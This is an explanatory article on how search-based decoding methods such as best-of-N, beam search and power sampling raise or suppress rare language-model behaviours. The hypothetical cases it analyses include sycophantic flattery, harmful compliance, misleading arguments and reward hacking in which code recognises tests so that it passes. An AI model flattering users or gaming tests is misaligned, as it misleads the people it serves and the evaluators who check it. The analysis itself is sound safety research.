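# Does search-based decoding amplify or suppress a language model's rare dispositions?

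## How a response is chosen, and what makes a behaviour rare

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to every possible response to a message. A separate procedure, called the decoding method, chooses the response the user gets. The simplest method draws one response at random according to these probabilities. Search-based decoding generates many full or partial responses, compares them and returns one according to some rule. It can therefore produce text that a single random draw almost never would, some of which may be deceptive, flattering or dangerous.

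Suppose a model flatters the user by praising a bad business plan once in a thousand random draws. A product built on the model draws a hundred responses to each message, a second program (the scorer) ranks them, and the user sees the top one. The chance that at least one of the hundred is flattering, called the exposure, is about 9.5%. If the scorer always ranks flattery first, the user gets flattery about 9.5% of the time, 95 times as often as from a single draw. If flattery doesn't affect the ranking, the rate stays at one in a thousand. If the scorer always ranks flattery last, the user sees it only when all hundred responses are flattering, which practically never happens. The amplification factor is the rate in returned responses divided by the rate in single random draws, and a value below 1 means suppression. In this example, it can be anywhere from practically zero to 95, depending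 on the scorer.

### From tokens to whole responses

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. At each step it computes a score for every token. A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it:

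P(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the model's output at each step is the entire probability distribution over next tokens, and that picking a token from it is a separate decision. If the decoder draws every token with the probability the model gave it, the finished text is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole responses. Deployed systems usually adjust the probabilities first. A toy example from *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026), with three tokens scored 3, 2 and 0, shows how.

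Temperature is a constant that divides every score before the softmax, and low temperatures favour tokens that were already likely. At temperature 1, the three tokens have probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. At 0.5 they have 88%, 12% and 0.2%, and at 2 they have 55%, 33% and 12%.

Top-p sampling sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With *p* at 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens remain, with probabilities of 73% and 27%, and the third can't be chosen. (Top-k sampling, a cruder method, keeps a fixed number of tokens.) Unlikely tokens are cut because small errors accumulate. Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of implausible tokens at a few percent. If it is 3%, an unadjusted draw of 500 tokens is all but certain to include at least one, and the model builds everything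 after it on that mistake.

Plain sampling means one random draw at a model's usual settings. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) lists the defaults for two open models. Llama-3.1 uses a temperature of 0.6 and a *p* of 0.9, and Qwen2.5 uses a temperature of 0.7, a *p* of 0.8 and at most 20 candidate tokens. These settings matter especially for rare behaviour. In the toy example, the third token's probability fell from 3.5% to zero, so a behaviour that could only begin with that token would never occur. A rate such as "once in a thousand" therefore means little unless the temperature is given. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a verification tool for language models, treats the settings as part of the distribution over which any probability is defined.

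### Methods that compare continuations

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it involves no randomness. It can miss the most probable text because it ignores how each choice affects later tokens. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability at most 0.30, although the best text beginning with B has probability 0.36.

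Beam search partly fixes this by keeping several partial texts. At each step it extends each one by every possible token, ranks the results by total probability and keeps the best *k*. With *k* = 2 it would find the better text in the example. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, describes beam search as a generalisation of greedy decoding, which keeps only one text. Translation systems have long used beam search, but according to Aboulalaâ, chat systems have largely stopped using it.

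Best-of-N draws N complete responses independently and returns the one the scorer ranks highest. The product in the opening case uses it with N = 100. It needs no access to the model's internals, and the compute it uses grows only in proportion to N, so it is easy to add to a model that someone else runs.

Tree search works on partial responses, usually one reasoning step at a time, and shifts its effort as it learns which beginnings look promising. The best-known version is Monte Carlo tree search, which came out of game-playing programs. It repeats a cycle:

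1. Select a partial response, weighing good results so far against how seldom the search has tried it.
2. Have the model write one or more next steps from there.
3. Estimate how good the result is, often by running a continuation to the end and scoring that.
4. Pass the estimate back up to all the earlier steps that led there.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the path with the best record. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical budgets for mathematics are 16 to 128 such trial runs.

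All of these methods search over responses to a fixed prompt, whereas much of the work on "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse, searches over prompts. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* that rewriting the prompt tests a model only indirectly and doesn't show what it could produce in response to the original prompt. Changing the prompt also changes the model's distribution over responses, and so can change the rate of flattery or harm. A search over responses keeps that distribution fixed and changes only how a response is chosen from it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, also treat decoding as separate from prompt engineering and training.

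Longer reasoning is easier to confuse with search, because both use extra computation. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) separates parallel methods, which generate several outputs independently, from sequential ones, which work through a problem in stages. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) discusses a very simple sequential method, which adds "Wait" to the model's text so that it keeps reasoning. A model that reasons for ten thousand tokens before answering has still sampled only one response. The reasoning may well change how often the model flatters, but no scorer has selected among alternatives. Tree search over reasoning steps combines longer reasoning with search, and it counts as search here because a scorer selects which branches to pursue.

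### Improbable strings and rare behaviours

It is tempting to call a response rare when the model gives it a tiny probability. Almost every long response would then be rare, including the dullest. If a decoder allows ten tokens at each step, Lin and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, a response of only 20 tokens can take 10²⁰ forms. Even the likeliest path through such a space soon becomes improbable. Aboulalaâ imagines a model whose favourite token always has probability 0.45. After ten steps the path made up entirely of favourites has a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and after a hundred steps about 1 in 5 × 10³⁴. (Aboulalaâ prints 1 in 10³⁷, which fits a favourite at 0.42.)

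Real chatbots are much more predictable than that, but the conclusion still holds. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured what they call the branching factor, the effective number of choices a model has per token. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The branching factor is often only about 1.2 for models trained to be helpful and safe. It was 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on science and mathematics questions.

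Each ordinary response a user gets is very improbable as an exact text. With a branching factor of 1.2, a typical 200-token response has a probability of roughly 1 in 1.2²⁰⁰, or 1 in 7 × 10¹⁵. At a billion draws a day, that exact text would appear about once in 19,000 years. With a branching factor of 1.28, the probability is roughly 1 in 3 × 10²¹.

In the business plan example, suppose for simplicity that the model has 7 × 10¹⁵ possible responses, all 200 tokens long and equally probable. If it flatters once in a thousand draws, seven trillion of those responses are flattering. Each flattering response is as probable as each candid one, so flattery is rare because there are fewer flattering responses. This can't be inferred from the probability of any one response.

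A behaviour can also be rare even when one response that shows it is far more likely than any single long response. The three-word response "Brilliant, do it" might have a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is hundreds of billions of times that of any single long response. If the model flatters in no other way, it still flatters only once in 10,000 draws on average.

A behaviour is a class of responses that a stated judge, either a person or another model, would label the same way, such as "praises the bad plan". The behaviour rate for a given prompt is the total probability of all responses in that class under plain sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this quantity the "elicitation probability". A model's disposition is the pattern of these rates across prompts. For example, a model may flatter people who write business plans and be blunt with poets.

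Evaluators can't add up 10¹⁵ probabilities, so they draw a sample of responses and count how many show the behaviour. This works when the behaviour's rate is well above one over the number of draws. When the rate is far below that, the count is almost always zero, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) observes that a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ then looks the same as one of 10⁻²⁰. In that paper the chance comes from random inputs to the model, but the same arithmetic applies here. An evaluator who draws a hundred responses to the business plan, as many as the product draws for every message, will see no flattery nine times in ten.

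### What a search maximises

An algorithm's name is little help in predicting what will happen to the flattery, because algorithms with the same name can optimise different things. The beam search that Welleck and colleagues describe ranks partial texts by the model's own probability. The one in *LATTS* (2025) has the same structure but ranks them by the score of a verifier, a separate program that estimates whether a line of reasoning is sound. Ji and colleagues argue that even token-level decoders differ mainly in what they optimise. In their account, a decoder picks the distribution over next tokens that maximises the average score minus λ times a penalty. With λ at zero, this gives greedy decoding. If the penalty falls on distributions that are too concentrated, it gives temperature sampling, and λ is the temperature. Three optimisation targets need separate treatment because their effects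 on rare behaviours differ.

A search can score responses by the model's own likelihood. If it found the most probable response, it would return the same text every time, so for any one prompt the flattery rate would be either zero or one instead of one in a thousand. The result would depend on a single string, which can be quite unlike the model's usual output. In an example from Welleck and colleagues, a coin has a 51% chance of heads, and the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. The behaviour rate is a sum over trillions of strings, so it puts very little constraint on whether the most probable one contains flattery.

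A search can also maximise an outside score from a verifier, a test suite that runs a program, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts how people would rate a response. Wei and colleagues find tree search most effective where a reliable check exists, as in mathematics and programming. Some systems have the model grade its own drafts, which still counts as an outside score because a model can give a high grade to text it would seldom write. The boundary isn't perfectly clean, because some tree searches also use the model's probabilities to choose which branch to explore. But as long as the outside score determines the final choice, whether the flattery is selected depends on how it scores, and a test suite for code and a reward model trained on human approval could score it very differently.

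The last target is misbehaviour itself. An auditor runs the search, and the judge that labels responses as unsafe also serves as the scorer. BOA, which Lin and colleagues built in 2025 and extended to AI agents in 2026, follows the branches that look most likely to end in a harmful response, even when the model assigns them little probability. Given enough computing time, such a search would find the flattering response whether its rate was one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The result goes to the auditor and never to a user, so an amplification factor does not apply. The auditor instead needs a likelihood budget, which limits how improbable a response may be, under the deployed settings, and still count as the model's own. Lin and colleagues note that a fixed cutoff would be useless because probabilities shrink exponentially with length, so they compare each response with what is typical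 for the same model at the same length.

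## How best-of-N selection changes the rate of a behaviour

The effect of best-of-N on a behaviour's rate can be calculated exactly from the rate under plain sampling, the number of draws, and where the scorer ranks responses that show the behaviour. The ranking determines whether the rate goes up or down.

### Exposure

Write p for the behaviour rate. A single draw fails to show the behaviour with probability 1 − p. The N draws are independent, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the exposure is what remains:

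exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.1% and N at 100, this gives the 9.5% in the business-plan example. The quick estimate N × p gives 10%, which is slightly high because it counts a batch more than once if it holds two or more flattering responses. Such batches become more common as N grows, so it takes 693 draws to reach a 50% chance of at least one flattering response and 2,995 to reach 95%.

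The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using it with a rate averaged over prompts can give a large overestimate. Suppose the model flatters in 10% of draws on one prompt in a hundred and never on the other ninety-nine. The average rate is still 0.1%, for which the formula gives a 9.5% chance of at least one flattering draw in a hundred. The actual chance is almost 100% on the susceptible prompt and zero on the rest, which averages to about 1%. For a given average rate, search can amplify a behaviour most when the risk is spread evenly across prompts.

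Exposure is an upper limit on how often users see the behaviour, because they see only the highest-scoring response. For the business plan, the returned rate is 9.5% if the scorer always ranks flattery first, 0.1% if flattery doesn't affect the ranking, and practically zero if the scorer always ranks it last.

### How much a high rank is worth

Few real scorers are so consistent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula that covers everything in between. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people rate highly. Sycophancy, in their paper, means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the formula holds for any behaviour.)

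The formula uses a response's score quantile, U, which is the probability that another response sampled for the same prompt scores no higher. A response with U = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the model's responses to that prompt.

Best-of-N returns the candidate that beats the other N − 1 in its batch. A response that beats each of them with probability U beats them all with probability U^(N−1). Any of the N draws could produce that response, so best-of-N returns it N × U^(N−1) times as often as a single draw would.

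At N = 100, this weight is 100 for the best response, 37 for one at the 99th percentile, and 0.003 for one at the 90th. For a median response it is about 10⁻²⁸. The break-even point is near U = 0.955, so only the top 4.5% of responses become more common and the rest become rarer. At N = 2, the break-even point is the median.

Now code the behaviour as 1 for responses that show it and 0 for the rest. Theorem 3 in Shapira and colleagues' paper is

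change in rate = N × Cov(behaviour, U^(N−1))

where the covariance, taken under plain sampling, is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when responses that show the behaviour tend to have high values of U^(N−1). The proof is short. The new rate is the average of N × behaviour × U^(N−1), by the weighting above. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 by construction, so U^(N−1) averages exactly 1/N, and the old rate p equals N × p × (average of U^(N−1)). Subtracting the old rate from the new gives the theorem.

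For a yes-or-no behaviour, dividing the new rate by p gives a form that is easier to use:

amplification factor = N × (average of U^(N−1) among responses that show the behaviour)

If the scores are unrelated to the behaviour, the responses that show it are spread evenly over the quantiles, so the average is 1/N and the factor is 1. If the scorer always ranks those responses first, they fill the top 0.1% of quantiles, and averaging over that range gives the exposure formula again. At N = 2, the factor is twice the behaviour's average quantile.

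Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores. A flattering response that scores slightly higher than its rivals wins as surely as one that scores much higher, so a small, consistent bias in a reward model can do as much damage as a large one if both produce the same ranking. In the idealised version of RLHF training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, by contrast, the size of the gap matters because training multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its score.

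Their proof assumes that no two candidates tie for the top score. That assumption is reasonable for a reward model with finely graded scores, but a test suite that only passes or fails programs produces ties constantly. If half of all programs pass, every passing program has U = 1, and at N = 100 the formula would give them a combined probability of 50. Breaking ties at random fixes this because it ranks the tied candidates.

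### A ceiling of N

Every quantile is at most 1, so every weight is at most N, and so is any average of the weights. Best-of-N therefore amplifies any behaviour by a factor of at most N.

In the worst case, best-of-100 multiplies the behaviour's rate by 95 for the business-plan product, close to the maximum of 100. For a behaviour with a rate of one in a million, the worst-case factor is 99.995. But a very rare behaviour remains rare even after this increase. Best-of-100 can raise a rate of one in a billion to at most one in ten million. For a service that answers a billion messages a day, that means up to 100 cases a day instead of one, which matters if the behaviour is helping someone build a weapon. To make such a behaviour common, the service would need roughly a billion draws per message.

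There is no matching limit on how far selection can lower a behaviour's rate. If a behaviour has a rate of 0.1% and responses showing it always rank last, its rate falls to one in a million with two draws and one in a billion with three. A behaviour with a rate of exactly zero stays at zero, because selection can only choose among the model's outputs.

A decade earlier, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had proposed a selection rule with a very similar guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the worry was an agent that maximises an incomplete goal, such as one that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they achieve the goal and picks at random from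 the top fraction q of that distribution.

Quantilization samples only from the top fraction q of the base distribution, so each action's probability there is its base probability divided by q, and every other action's is zero. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states formally that no action becomes more than 1/q times as common. The expected harm from side effects, by any measure, is therefore at most 1/q times the harm under the base distribution, provided that side effects are never beneficial. If q is 1%, the limit is 100 times. If the base distribution is plain sampling from the model, the same limit applies to the rate of any behaviour.

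*When to use quantilization* explains that the largest ratio is capped because we may not know which responses are harmful. Even if the model seldom writes harmful responses, a selection rule that makes some response *t* times as common might have picked a harmful one, so the worst case is *t* times the original harm. A rule that always returned the highest-scoring response would have no useful cap, because in the imaginary model with 7 × 10¹⁵ equally probable responses, it would make one of them 7 × 10¹⁵ times as common. Taylor also proved that, among all rules with a given cap, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score.

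Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q at 1% have the same cap, so they make a fair comparison. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive how often each method's output outscores a plain draw. For best-of-N, the rate is at most N/(N + 1), or 99.0% here. Their rewind-and-repeat procedure, which keeps drawing until a response clears a threshold, is equivalent to a quantilizer. With the threshold at the top 1%, it needs 100 draws on average and outscores a plain draw 99.5% of the time (1 − q/2). If every flattering response ranked at the top, the quantilizer would return flattery 10% of the time and best-of-100 9.5% of the time. The two methods are close enough that a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-N as a simpler substitute.

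Best-of-N matches a quantilizer more closely when the scorer only passes or fails programs. If a share s of programs passes the tests, best-of-N with enough draws returns a random passing program, as a quantilizer with q = s does. Further draws then change nothing, so a behaviour's rate can rise by a factor of at most 1/s, however large N becomes. Suppose the model cheats in 0.1% of its programs by writing code that recognises the tests, and these programs always pass. If 20% of all programs pass, a long enough search returns a cheating program 0.5% of the time. On a task so hard that honest programs pass only 0.01% of the time, that figure is 91%, because ten of every eleven passing programs are cheats. The scorer can't detect cheating in either case, and the rates differ because honest programs pass much less often on the harder task.

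None of these caps helps much with a behaviour that is already fairly common, since 100 times 1% is 100%. The caps also reduce performance somewhat, as Carey found with three simulated control tasks whose scores were deliberately flawed. Agents that maximised the score exploited the flaw in all three and did badly at the real task. Quantilizers did better, but imitating human play beat or roughly matched them almost everywhere, with the clear exception of a hopping robot with q at 1%. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recorded attempts, so they followed the rule only approximately.

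### Average distance is a weaker guarantee

Much of the literature on best-of-N quotes a different limit, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far selection moves the model from its original distribution. For each returned response, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over everything the method returns. For best-of-N the result is at most

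log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. The weighting explains where this comes from. The log ratio for a response at quantile U is log N + (N − 1) log U, and log U averages −1/N over the responses that win. At N = 100 the limit is about 3.6, against 4.6 for the logarithm of the largest possible ratio.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression, which several earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However large N gets, selection can at most return the preferred output every time, which gives a distance of log 2, or 0.69, while the expression keeps growing. The gap is negligible for long responses. They also showed that it is less than 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely response, a bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹² for the imaginary model above.

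By this measure, best-of-N does better than a quantilizer. The 1% quantilizer has a distance of 4.6, and a quantilizer limited to a distance of 3.6 would beat a plain draw about 98.7% of the time, slightly less often than best-of-100. So which method looks better depends on whether one limits the average ratio or the largest ratio.

For rare behaviours, the largest ratio matters more than the KL divergence, which is an average and can stay modest while a small part of the distribution, such as a rare behaviour, grows greatly. A KL divergence of at most 3.6 would by itself allow a method to raise flattery from 0.1% to about 62%. With N = 100, the ceiling of N limits the rate to 10%, and the exposure formula gives 9.5%. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergences, a family of distances with an adjustable order. Raising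 the order puts more emphasis on the largest ratios, and the bound for best-of-N then tends to log N, which corresponds to the same ceiling of N.

### When more draws reverse the direction

The exponent in U^(N−1) depends on N, so the same scorer can suppress a behaviour at one setting and amplify it at another.

Suppose the model flatters in 1% of draws. Nine tenths of the flattering responses gush, and the scorer places them below everything else the model writes. The remaining tenth read like a careful consultant's report, and the scorer places them above everything else. The returned response then flatters if the batch contains at least one polished piece of flattery, or if all the candidates gush:

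returned rate = 1 − 0.999^N + 0.009^N

| Draws (N) | Exposure | Returned rate | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 63 |

With two draws, the gushing responses nearly always lose to the other draw and the polished ones double from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the total rate of flattery falls by four fifths, from 1% to 0.2%. With ten draws, polished flattery alone reaches 1%. The factor is then back to 1, even though the user now gets almost no gushing flattery and ten times as much of the polished kind. With more draws, the rate keeps climbing towards 100%.

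A developer who tested this product with four draws would measure a flattery rate of 0.4% and might reasonably conclude that selection by the scorer reduces flattery. Comparing average scores would support the same conclusion, because the flattering responses have an average quantile of only about 0.1. That average determines the result at N = 2 but becomes less informative with every additional draw. Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that a few rare responses with extreme scores can reverse the direction of the effect in training, although in their experiments average scores did predict whether sycophancy rose or fell. Plain sampling can also miss the dangerous tenth of flattering responses, which are the polished ones. A thousand draws contain about ten flattering responses, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is polished.

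The rate can instead rise and then fall as N grows if the behaviour scores above most responses but below the very best. For example, a behaviour with a rate of 1%, ranked entirely between the 98th and 99th percentiles, has a returned rate of 0.99^N − 0.98^N. This rises to about 25% near 70 draws and drops below the original 1% at around 460. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe how the true quality of responses can also rise and then fall as N grows, or fall and then rise. If a behaviour is spread over several parts of the ranking, its rate can change direction more than once. In the example above, if a further 0.01% of responses showed the behaviour and outscored everything else, the rate would rise to about 26%, fall to between 5% and 6%, and then rise towards 100%.

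Measuring a behaviour's rate at one value of N therefore doesn't establish its rate at another. But for any N, best-of-N selection can raise the rate to at most N times that of a single sample, and if the behaviour is rare enough, that limit may be all the assurance a developer needs.

### Choosing at every step

The maximum possible increase in a behaviour's rate is far higher for methods that compare unfinished responses. Beirami and colleagues analyse a blockwise version of best-of-N, which they describe as a simple form of tree search. The model writes N continuations of a fixed length, the scorer picks one, and the model writes N more from there.

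The full search tree has N continuations from the start, N more from each of those, and so on for T steps, giving N^T complete paths. Each path, taken by itself, is an ordinary draw from the model and shows the behaviour with probability p. The chance that at least one path shows it is therefore at most N^T × p. The search ends on one of these paths whichever scorer it uses, so its rate of the behaviour can't exceed this bound. So the amplification factor is at most N^T, as long as that keeps the rate below 100%. With T = 1, this is the ordinary ceiling of N.

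For the same amount of generated text, selecting at each of T steps can raise a behaviour's rate by a factor of up to N^T, compared with N for selecting among finished responses. Suppose a misleading argument has five steps, and the model has a 1% chance of taking each one, given that it has taken the previous ones. The model then produces the full argument once in ten billion responses. Best-of-100 over finished responses can raise that rate to one in a hundred million at most. If a scorer instead chooses among 100 options at every step, and always ranks a misleading option first when there is one, each step goes wrong with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and all five go wrong with probability 10%. Both searches generate 500 steps of text, but the stepwise search returns the misleading argument at least ten million times as often.

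Such extreme amplification depends on two conditions. First, the rarity has to be spread over the steps. If it all came from an opening that the model writes once in ten billion times, and the rest followed automatically, stepwise search would amplify the behaviour no more than best-of-100. Second, the scorer has to give the behaviour higher scores before it is complete. If it scores all options equally until the last step and then ranks the misleading option first, the amplification factor is only 63.

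Suppression is easier than amplification, at least for a behaviour that needs all of its steps. If a misleading argument takes five steps and the scorer reliably ranks the misleading option last at just one of them, the argument almost never reaches the user, whatever happens at the other four.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the KL divergence of the blockwise method is at most the expected number of blocks times the bound for a single choice. For five choices among 100 options, that is about 18. This bound grows in proportion to the number of blocks, while the ceiling on the factor by which a behaviour's rate can rise grows exponentially. They also report that blockwise selection reaches similar trade-offs between score and KL divergence with a tenth as many candidates, which is a practical reason to use it.

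Quantilizers have the same weakness. One that picks from the top 10% of options at each of five steps can raise an option's probability at most tenfold per step, but it can raise the probability of a whole sequence up to 100,000-fold. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* makes the same point about daily stock trading, where correlated decisions can compound into something worse. An obvious remedy is to rank whole sequences and apply the tenfold cap once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a related idea for Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential decisions, by choosing a complete policy instead of one action at a time.

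All of these ceilings depend on the candidates being random draws from the model. Classical beam search considers every token in the vocabulary at each step, so even a token with a probability of one in a trillion is compared with the common ones. Because the number of draws doesn't limit which tokens are considered, only the scorer can keep that token out of the result, and the scorer here is the model's own likelihood.

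## Searching for the most likely response

There is a plausible argument that searching for the most likely response suppresses rare behaviour. A model that refuses a harmful request 99% of the time gives 99% of its probability to refusals. The most likely response should therefore be a refusal, and a search that finds it should return a refusal every time.

The argument holds only if the search finds the most probable response and that response is an instance of the most common behaviour. Practical search methods meet the first condition only roughly. The second can fail because a behaviour can be common by having very many wordings, each of them improbable.

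### One likely wording against many unlikely ones

Suppose the model refuses 99% of the time, in 10,000 equally probable wordings, and complies 1% of the time, always with the same harmful text. Each refusal then has a probability of 0.0099%, about a hundredth of the harmful text's 1%. A search for the most probable response therefore returns the harmful text every time, an amplification factor of 100.

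A milder approach is to sample from the power distribution, which favours probable responses without always returning the top one. It raises the probability of each complete response to a power α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If α is 2, the harmful text's probability becomes 0.01², or 0.0001, and the refusals total 10,000 × 0.000099², or about 0.000098. After rescaling, the harmful text has a probability of 50.5%, which rises to 99.99% if α is 4.

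The general rule resembles the one for best-of-N. Write P for the probability of a complete response. Adding up P^α over all the responses that show a behaviour gives the behaviour rate times the average of P^(α−1) among those responses. So the odds of the behaviour change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (average of P^(α−1) among responses that show it) ÷ (the same average among the rest)

In the example, the harmful text is 101 times as probable as any one refusal. Squaring the probabilities multiplies the harmful text's odds of 1 to 99 by 101, and raising them to the fourth power multiplies the odds by 101³, or about a million.

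Searching for the most likely response can raise a rare response's probability by more than a factor of N, which is the limit for best-of-N. If best-of-100 used likelihood as its scorer, it would return the harmful text whenever it drew it, which happens 63% of the time. If the harmful text instead had a one-in-a-million probability and the refusals were divided evenly among ten billion wordings, best-of-100 could return the harmful text at most once in 10,000 responses. The power distribution with α = 4 would return it with a probability of 99.9999%.

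The same arithmetic can also make a model more accurate. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) starts from a model that gives the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer, but usually answers wrongly because the wrong answers are more probable in total. Raising the probabilities to a power greater than 1 then makes the correct answer more common.

Favouring more probable responses can also make answers worse. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found this with majority voting, where a model answers a question several times and the most frequent answer wins. Replacing ordinary samples with samples from an approximate power distribution (α = 4) lowered scores in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. A correct answer that the model reaches by several moderately probable lines of reasoning can lose to a wrong answer with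 one very probable line. In the setting the paper analysed in detail, the total probability of correct answers rose, but the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose more.

They also found that the effect of a given α varies widely between problems. It changes almost nothing when responses have similar probabilities, but it can put nearly all the probability on a few responses when they differ a lot. If chatbot requests vary as much as these problems, the same α could leave the refusal rate unchanged on one request and change it drastically on another.

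One fix is to add up the probabilities first and then raise the totals to a power. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) does this for models that reason before they answer. It sums the probability of an answer over all the lines of reasoning that lead to it, so an answer is no longer at a disadvantage when its probability is spread over many routes. If the totals were for "refuses" and "complies", the original argument would hold, and the fourth power would reduce a 1% behaviour to about one in 96 million. But the method sums over reasoning, not over wordings of the final answer. Ten thousand differently worded refusals would still count as separate answers unless something first grouped them together.

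### Power sampling and token-level temperature

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced sampling from the power distribution as a way to improve a model's reasoning without further training. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete text to the power α. Sampling at a temperature of 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time. For each possible next token, low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities of all the continuations and then raises the total to the power α, whereas the power distribution raises each continuation's probability to the power α before adding. The power distribution therefore favours tokens that lead to a few very probable texts over tokens that lead to many improbable ones.

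The harmful example shows how much this can matter. Let every refusal begin with "I" and continue with four more tokens, each with ten equally probable options, which makes 10,000 wordings. Let the harmful text begin with "Sure", after which every token is certain. All the methods below favour likely text in some sense:

| Decoding method | Chance of the harmful text |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1% |
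| Temperature 1/4 at each token | about 1 in 96 million |
| Greedy decoding | 0 |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 0 |
| Beam search, 11 partial texts | 100% |
| Best-of-100, ranked by likelihood | 63% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 99.99% |

Temperature sampling and greedy decoding choose between refusal and harm at the first token, where "I" has a probability of 99% and "Sure" has 1%. Beam search with ten places drops "Sure" at the second token, because ten refusals with 9.9% each fill the beam. With eleven places, the beam keeps "Sure". At the third token each refusal is down to 0.99% while the harmful text is still at 1%, so the harmful text leads from then on. A wider beam is better at finding the most probable response, and here that means the output goes from never harmful to always harmful.

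Practical power sampling doesn't reach the last row of the table. Karan and Du's program writes a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it repeats a short cycle, ten times in the main experiments:

1. Pick a random position in the text so far.
2. Rewrite everything from there on at a low temperature.
3. Accept or reject the new version, with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the model and how easily the rewriting step produces it.

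With enough repetitions, the results would follow the power distribution exactly, but even ten make the program generate about nine times as much text as usual. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a variant that runs up to 12.6 times faster. In the example, a rewrite at temperature 1/4 begins with "Sure" only once in 96 million attempts. The program would accept the harmful text almost at once if it came up, but the chance of it coming up in one first draft and ten rewrites is below one in eight million. The practical approximation therefore almost eliminates the harm that the ideal distribution makes nearly certain.

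Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, confirm that power sampling works very differently in practice than in theory. All three samplers they examined mostly keep the most likely candidates and discard the rest, and changing α has little effect on this. One sampler works with 64 partial responses at once. Within 64 tokens, the weight was concentrated on so few of them that the effective sample size was about eight, and by the end all 64 came from six distinct beginnings. A much simpler procedure, which periodically keeps the most likely partial texts and copies them, reproduced most of the gains. The effect on rare behaviour therefore depends heavily on which candidates the sampler happens to propose, and the formula with α describes a limit that current systems don't approach.

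### Repetition and empty responses

In Karan and Du's tests on MATH500, a set of competition problems, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. Low temperature alone reached 69.0%, about three quarters of power sampling's gain.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested power sampling on newer models, with the same α and number of rewrites. It again helped on MATH-500, by 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling, but gave no consistent gain on AIME, a harder American mathematics competition. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.75% of the AIME problems from 2025 with power sampling and 9.58% without it, but greedy decoding did about as well as power sampling. On the problems from 2022–2024, power sampling made no difference.

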